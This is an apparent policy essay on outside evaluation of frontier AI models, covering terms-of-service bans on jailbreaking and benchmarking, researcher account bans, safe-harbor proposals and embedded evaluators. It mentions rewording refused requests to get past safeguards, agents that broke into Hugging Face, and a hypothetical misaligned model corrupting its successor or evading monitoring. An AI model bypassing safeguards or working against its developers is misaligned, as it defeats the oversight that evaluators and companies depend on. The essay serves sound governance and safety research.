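Companies also forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports such a ban in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others. Anthropic's disclosure policy of December 2023 explicitly ruled out "adversarial testing". Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide from October 2026, still warns that trying to jailbreak these models can put customers' accounts at risk. An evaluator who rewords a refused request until it works may therefore lose their account.

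Some terms of service also restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and the hosting company Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Gao and colleagues' audit of Together AI's copies of Llama might breach that clause today. Most developers have a vaguer rule against using their models to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that only three of the nine developers they studied permit outsiders to benchmark their models.

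| Terms on benchmarking | Developers |
|---|---|
| Explicit ban | Cohere |
| Ban on competing products, which could extend to benchmarking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI |
| Neither restriction | Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 |

This is a broad reading of the five vaguer contracts. A university group that publishes a table of scores and sells nothing isn't obviously building a competing product. If only explicit bans count, the number of developers that restrict benchmarking falls from six to one. Abraham and Bucknall defend their reading by pointing out that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025. News reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

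A group that trains models would find it harder to argue that the competing-product clause doesn't apply. This would include a university that followed AISI's example and tested for sandbagging by buying transcripts from one company's model and training another company's model on them.

### From a flag to an appeal

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles serious misuse. Investigators learn of possible misuse from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. They then review the customer's activity, try to identify the customer, and ban the accounts involved.

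Anthropic also scores accounts for cyber risk, based on their activity in the Claude app, Claude Code and the API. Up to 35 points depend on the clarity of the customer's intent, their apparent skill, threat intelligence about them and any attempts to avoid detection. An honest evaluator could score high because the test prompts state a harmful goal, the tasks require skill, and rewording a refused request resembles evasion. Whether or not such a score leads to a ban, a thorough evaluator is difficult to tell from an attacker by looking at the traffic.

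A banned customer can usually appeal. ChatGPT customers use a link in the notice or an online form, Gemini customers follow the instructions they receive, and Claude customers log in with the banned account to reach a form. This is an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of seven companies. The three did not include Google or Anthropic. But according to Kiến Thức, the companies publish no uniform deadline for deciding appeals.

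### The log4j ban

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking full administrative control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), OpenAI's email gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, but it didn't identify the offending activity. The researcher reported losing about $500 and a stock of usage resets.

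The researcher said they had only reverse-engineered software (taken it apart to see how it works) and had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* presents the link between the television and the ban as log4j's claim. But the article also quotes OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni as saying that nobody should lose their account for reverse-engineering a device and that the blocks were largely accidental.

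OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, eleven days after the ban. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), OpenAI apologised by email and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email didn't mention reverse engineering, so other researchers can't tell from it what they may safely do.

The case shows that OpenAI can mistake legitimate security work for abuse, and that correcting the mistake took eleven days even though the ban had attracted a lot of publicity. It doesn't show how OpenAI treats evaluators, because the researcher was studying a television rather than evaluating a model. Among less prominent customers, CafeF mentions one who said OpenAI rejected an appeal within an hour with a form letter, and another who said their account came back about 20 minutes after they had appealed several times. Neither story has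 independent confirmation.

### What a laboratory loses

If a research group shares one account, a suspension cuts off all its projects, including harmless ones such as sorting survey answers. If each hazard study carried a 5% risk of suspension, a group that ran ten of them on the same account would have about a 40% chance of at least one suspension. Google's restrictions can sometimes affect a customer's whole Google account, which may contain the group's email and documents.

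Even a short suspension can ruin a study if it comes at the wrong time. Google gave eleven days' notice before it retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and log4j's ban would have lasted the whole of that period. A suspension halfway through an experiment can also put weeks between the two halves, and the company may have changed its filters in that time.

Researchers can reduce the damage from an account ban by exporting their data regularly and, if the company allows it, keeping hazard studies on a separate account. Opening a new account to get around a ban may itself break the rules and hurt an appeal. Longpre and colleagues report that the image-generation company Midjourney also blocked banned customers' credit cards and email addresses.

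### Bans of people who were testing models

Longpre and colleagues know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many people the companies suspended, what those people had typed, or whether they got their accounts back.

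The safe harbor paper describes one case, which involves Midjourney. Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended their account without warning or explanation. Replacement subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is a first-hand account from one side of the dispute. Midjourney's terms at the time included this warning to customers whose copyright infringement cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

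Neither Southen nor log4j was testing for dangerous capabilities. The public evidence described here includes no detailed case of a company banning someone for that kind of test, although some of the anonymous suspensions may have been for that reason. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, say companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening" to ban people who expose flaws. The threat is implicit because it comes mainly from the terms of service.

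### How fear of a ban affects research

Most of the evidence that this threat discourages research comes from informal discussions Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with others in the field. Researchers described waiting until someone else had tried a method without getting banned. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish. Some also chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have been more revealing.

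The sample excludes people who gave up before starting, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how common giving up is. It also consists of people who want the rules to change. The terms evidently didn't stop red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) in general. Longpre and colleagues cite many jailbreaks and other attacks that outsiders published despite the terms, and they say that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

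More plausibly, the terms affect which questions researchers choose. A researcher can demonstrate a jailbreak on a fairly mild request, which is less likely to get them banned, but no mild request will show whether a model can help with a dangerous pathogen. If a group decides not to run such a test, readers have no sign that anything is missing, whereas a blocked test at least leaves a record.

Researchers who only need a capable assistant can switch to an open-weight model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, which refused many of its requests. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions, according to 凤凰网. The security consultant Matt Brown used a later GLM model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. An evaluator of GPT-6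 Astra can't switch, because Astra is the model they are studying.

### Legal exposure

In the United States, a researcher who breaks the terms of service risks a claim for breach of contract. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) could add to this risk, because it allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or beyond what their authorization covers. A company could argue that a customer who jailbreaks its model has done so. Longpre and colleagues say that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models, and it isn't obvious that sending a jailbreak prompt to a service one has paid for counts as exceeding authorized access.

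Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers have found this restrictive enough to ask for an exemption. In 2023, a petitioner asked for a similar one to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests with advice from the US Copyright Office, refused in October 2024. The Office thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change. This seems right about account bans, because a company doesn't need copyright law to close an account.

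Longpre and colleagues take their examples of legal action mainly from computer security and social media. They cite a news report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit. The closest example involving an AI company is OpenAI's claim that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company. OpenAI made the claim while defending itself in that lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of the legal risk to a university evaluator. A lawsuit over an ordinary hazard test seems much less likely than a ban, but it could be ruinous for an individual researcher, and a university's lawyers may object to even a small risk.

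Evaluators may also risk criminal charges. Many violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can be crimes, as can circumventing copyright protections wilfully for commercial gain. Some generated content, particularly images, is illegal whatever the reason for making it. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". Jailbreaking a model arguably fits that definition, but measuring how well the model can plan a cyberattack fits less well, because the evaluator is looking for an ability and the model may be working as its developer intended. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

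The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to describe their adversarial testing in the technical documentation they provide to the EU. This requirement doesn't authorise outsiders to test the models themselves. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators create a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking by academics and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a fixed period.

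### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary commitments, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company states that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

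The protection depends on what a researcher did, which a court can examine afterwards, so researchers don't need the company's approval in advance. Longpre and colleagues argue that this doesn't protect criminals, because they won't have followed the rules. They also insist that a company must not be the only one to decide who acted in good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

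A promise not to sue doesn't keep an account open. The technical safe harbor therefore commits a company to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone it has banned by mistake. It also promises not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. A company could do this in two ways:

- Trusted universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own API keys. The organisation answers for any misuse of those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.
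- The company keeps control of access but commits to clear criteria, reasons for its decisions and, ideally, independent review of appeals.

Advance approval suits hazard testing better than appeals after the fact, because someone who has obtained dangerous biological instructions by posing as a researcher keeps them whatever an appeal panel decides. It also means that researchers with unusual requests don't have to be suspended before anyone reviews them. Its weakness is that companies can choose a few friendly partners and leave out their critics.

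With the safe harbors, researchers could keep testing different prompts without worrying that the next one would get their account closed, but neither would give them a better view of the model. The input and output classifiers could still stop the same twenty runs out of forty, and the company could still hide the model's reasoning.

### What companies have promised

By March 2024, several companies had safe harbors, but most were narrow. The table is based on the assessment by Longpre and colleagues, and the companies may have changed their policies since.

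| Company | Safe harbor in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" |
| Anthropic | mainly security research, with Anthropic alone deciding who acted in good faith |
| Meta | security research only, with the same discretion for Meta |
| Cohere | yes, with full credit |
| Google, Inflection, Midjourney | no credit |

OpenAI added the two research categories after reading a draft of the proposal, so outside pressure had some effect. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. OpenAI says that it values hackers who act in good faith and invites them to report vulnerabilities, but this is weaker than a promise not to ban them for looking. Cohere was the only company with full credit for its safe harbor in 2024, yet it had the most explicit ban on benchmarking in 2026.

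HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026 that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers if a third party sues them. CyberScoop reports that the framework is also meant to cover AI safety research on unintended behaviour that can affect security.

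The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a shop that builds a chatbot on GPT-6 Astra could authorise tests of the chatbot but not of OpenAI's model. HackerOne's announcement contains no promise to keep researchers' accounts open and names no adopters. It mentions Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to adopt the framework.

HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research offers a better way to settle disagreements about good faith than letting the company decide. It asks researchers to check borderline plans in advance, and tells both sides to look to common security research practices if they disagree. Applying this to hazard tests would require similar agreement about good practice, but Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers disagreed even about whether to warn a company before publishing.

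### The case for banning first

Companies have good reason not to accept every customer's claim to be a researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance* says that the banned users often phrased their prompts as academic or technical questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. That person could have cited a record of paid security research.

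The hardest cases in Anthropic's report involve biology. In May 2026, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. The researchers planned to identify mutations that enhanced the virus, engineer them into it and select the most harmful versions in live animals. Such work can help develop vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous, and the researchers intended to do it at a military institute.

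Anthropic banned the associated accounts without establishing what the research was for. It says of the scientists in all five of its biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. Asking the scientists might not have helped. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive.

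This is a strong argument against a safe harbor that protects people based only on what they say, but a much weaker one against protecting identified evaluators. In all five cases, customers had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had used resellers or invented identities. An evaluator who used a university's account in a country Anthropic serves and submitted a test plan beforehand would show none of these signs. These scientists also wanted Claude's help with their own research, whereas an evaluator wants to know whether Claude can provide such help.

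Bans also seem to work poorly against determined customers. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. In the same period, a university that obeyed its ban would still have been waiting for an answer to its appeal.

Anthropic's classifiers probably did more than its bans to limit the help these customers received. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could provide little more than clerical help. But in a third case, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it.

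If a company promised not to ban approved evaluators but kept its classifiers on, the main added risk would be that a dishonest evaluator could keep trying to get past the classifiers. The company could limit that risk by reading the transcripts and asking the evaluator's university about anything alarming before closing the account.

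## Pre-release testing and vetted researcher access

Even an evaluator with a secure account can't test a model through the public API until the company launches it. By then, the company has decided that the model is safe enough to release. If a university group finds a dangerous ability three weeks after launch, the company can still tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but attackers will have had the same three weeks to find that ability.

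### Models that most outsiders never test

Some models are never released to the public. A university group without an invitation to use Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can't check AISI's results on it or test it on other tasks. Restricting access means fewer people could misuse the model, but also that fewer could find a problem that Anthropic and its chosen testers missed.

Companies also use models internally before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might run without authorisation or try to corrupt the model that will replace it. The damage would depend partly on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, and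 nobody can learn about those by querying the model. Apollo had an interest in its conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion.

METR has tried assessing companies on its own schedule. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of releases, so it can cover models that never become public.

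### How long outside testers get

According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Testers need both because they can use an early checkpoint to adapt their tools, but the company may change the model before release, so they should repeat the important tests on the version it plans to release.

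Testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun what failed, so they mostly find obvious problems.

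A week is short even for a test that is ready to run. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, an evaluator working around the clock could complete about 200 runs of 50 million tokens in that time. That is fewer than three runs for each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks, and even three failures in three runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Four weeks would allow about eleven runs per task, and eleven failures would lower that upper bound to 24%. A company can raise the rate limit for its testers, but the testers still need time to read transcripts and find faulty tasks.

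Charnock and colleagues point out that access to token probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because evaluators need fewer samples. Extra documentation helps less, because testers with only a few days are unlikely to read it all.

### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

The Code of Practice puts into practice the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues report. The access must be "appropriate", and the Code describes three standards that could count:

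- "Best practice" covers the methods that model providers accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- "The state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.
- "More innovative" methods are more advanced than the state of the art.

Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three access levels, from AL1 for best practice to AL3 for more innovative methods. AL1 already includes access to a helpful-only model and raw reasoning. They justify this partly by the Code's rules on post-release monitoring, which require companies to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought. They argue that providing the same access before release would carry similar costs and security risks.

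This is a reasonable reading of the Code, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret it differently. The definition of best practice is also partly circular, because it depends on what companies already accept. A company that wants to give evaluators less access can point to competitors that do the same.

The rules on monitoring after release are the most promising part of the Code for academics. A helpful-only model with readable reasoning would remove two of the biggest obstacles to testing through a public API. But a company would first have to accept a university group as an evaluator, and the commitments Charnock and colleagues describe don't require it to accept every researcher who applies.

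The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever property they are testing, so the standard suits many kinds of test. Evaluators should also receive relevant system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities.

AEF-1 is weaker on fine-tuning, which it recommends for models that users can fine-tune. Customers can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra, so this recommendation wouldn't cover it. Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to look for hidden ability, but an evaluator would have to request fine-tuning access under the general rule about sufficient access.

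The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites early adoption of the AEF-1 standard and links to work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. A university could write the standard into an agreement with a company, but it would first have to find a willing company.

### Programmes for vetted customers

A security researcher can instead apply to a programme for vetted customers. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, through which it checks applicants' identity and trustworthiness and gives approved researchers more permissive models for defensive security work. Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help a group that studies biological risks.

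Even in cybersecurity, such a programme suits evaluators poorly because it serves people who want to use the model, for example to find and fix flaws in a client's software. An evaluator wants to know how much damage the model could do, which may mean asking it to take over an entire network. A company could therefore give defenders everything they need and still block an evaluator's most important tests.

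Approved researchers could run the same tasks on the ordinary model and the permissive one. If the permissive model did much better, safeguards would probably explain many of the ordinary model's failures. The comparison works only if the two are otherwise the same model, which rules out GPT-5.6 Cyber because OpenAI trained it specially for security work. The researchers would also need to know which safeguards were still active on the permissive version.

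### The security case against wider access

In a Google-funded project, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving evaluators more access and grouped those risks into seven categories.

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model by taking its weights or through distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a company's training methods to build a similar model. Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor. The other categories are jailbreaks, accidental exposure of sensitive information, stolen credentials, and access that stays active after the evaluation ends. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these failures.

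The table shows their ratings of how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. A dash means that they gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | medium | low | – | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
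| Reading internals | high | medium | – | medium | medium | high | medium | – |
| Changing internals | medium | – | high | high | high | medium | medium | high |
| Configuration | – | – | low | medium | – | medium | medium | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | medium | high | medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | medium | low | high | medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | medium | – | – | – | high |
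| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | low | medium | medium | high | high |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. The rating is the same whether the evaluator is a government institute or a stranger. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

The first row of the matrix gives companies little reason to refuse vetted evaluators, because its only high rating is for jailbreaks, which any paying customer can already attempt. However, the row combines final answers, token probabilities and raw reasoning, so it doesn't show how much extra risk a company takes by revealing either of the last two. For example, raw reasoning probably makes distillation easier, but the matrix doesn't rate it separately.

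The third row has a similar problem, because it covers everything from fine-tuning to full control of the weights. Hurel and colleagues regard manipulation as serious partly because it affects everyone who later uses the altered model. But if an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy and the company deletes it afterwards, no other customer uses it. The evaluator could still use that copy for an attack, so the high rating for weaponisation is easier to justify.

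There is little evidence that evaluators themselves cause leaks. Many of the paper's examples involve other people, such as a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and hackers who stole login tokens for a sales chatbot. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of a closed model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse access through a company's own servers.

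### Research APIs, enclaves and on-site work

A research API like the one Bucknall and Trager proposed could give evaluators deeper access to a model while its weights stayed on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning and token probabilities, is "clearly within reach" for companies today. Some companies have sold both to ordinary customers, so the technical obstacles can't be very large.

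A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. This protects both the company and the evaluator. The company could load the weights and the evaluator its private tasks, and the enclave would run the test and release only the results that both had agreed to share. With such an enclave, METR might have been able to use its private tasks when it studied OpenAI's raw reasoning traces. But Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

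Evaluators can also work at the company's offices. Other industries use supervised document rooms, escorts and background checks to protect secrets during inspections. On-site work is well suited to reading documents and talking with staff, which an API doesn't allow. But it is expensive for small groups, and university researchers may not be able to leave their teaching for several months.

Hurel and colleagues recommend some security measures that could make the research worse, such as contracts that forbid "distillation-style" logging and require evaluators to destroy data. An evaluator who saves thousands of complete transcripts so that others can regrade them may appear to be violating the logging ban. A contract could instead allow evaluators to store transcripts securely but forbid training models on them. Hurel and colleagues also recommend, more helpfully, liability waivers for good-faith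 research and a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

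Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic began by hosting METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

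The restriction on architecture could matter. If Anthropic adopted looped Transformers, as OpenAI did for Astra, METR would need to know about it to judge how far it could trust the model's reasoning traces.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each.

| Company | Evaluator | What the evaluator examines |
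|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | risks, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | model evaluations, resistance to attack and whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
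| OpenAI | METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models |
| OpenAI | Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | models' internal workings during training |

Companies usually refuse to let outsiders study the internals of closed frontier models, but Goodfire's agreement is an exception. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, whereas it had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo will also see the code, data and rewards from some training runs, so it can check whether training encouraged a model to deceive people. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had to rely on what OpenAI told it about training.

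OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (what its models are inclined to do) and safeguards (whether the company would notice). None of them mainly measures how well a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. SecureBio's work at Anthropic is closer to measuring these capabilities, but it consists of reviewing a chapter of the company's report.

The terms also fall short of what Altman promised, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he welcomes the choice of partners. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected and authorised, although it can suggest others. An ordinary employee who became suspicious could instead ask a colleague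 on another team. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unfavourable.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

Both companies choose their own evaluators. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks the companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them disagree in public. It also says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

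Accenture doesn't fit that description well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but the firm has a commercial reason not to embarrass a partner. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, though he also cites a report that it turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

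Independent work is hard to fund. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, but few organisations can afford to place a team inside a company for months. A shared fund could pay evaluators without any one company being able to cut off their income. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

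Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic has since sorted evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove certain details. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. It can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

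Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These disclosures help protect against a misleading report, but readers may still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. A university group using the public API can usually publish everything it observes, though it has far less access to the model.

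Evaluators who depend on interviews also need employees to speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, which could make Apollo's interviews less informative.

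None of the evaluators in the table is a university. The signatories of the Forum's letter, who include many academics, say that embedded evaluators should complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers. Embedded teams could, at little cost, run tests that academics have designed. For example, if Anthropic agreed, METR's staff there could run a university's cyber tasks on an unreleased model and return the scores, so the university group wouldn't need its own access.
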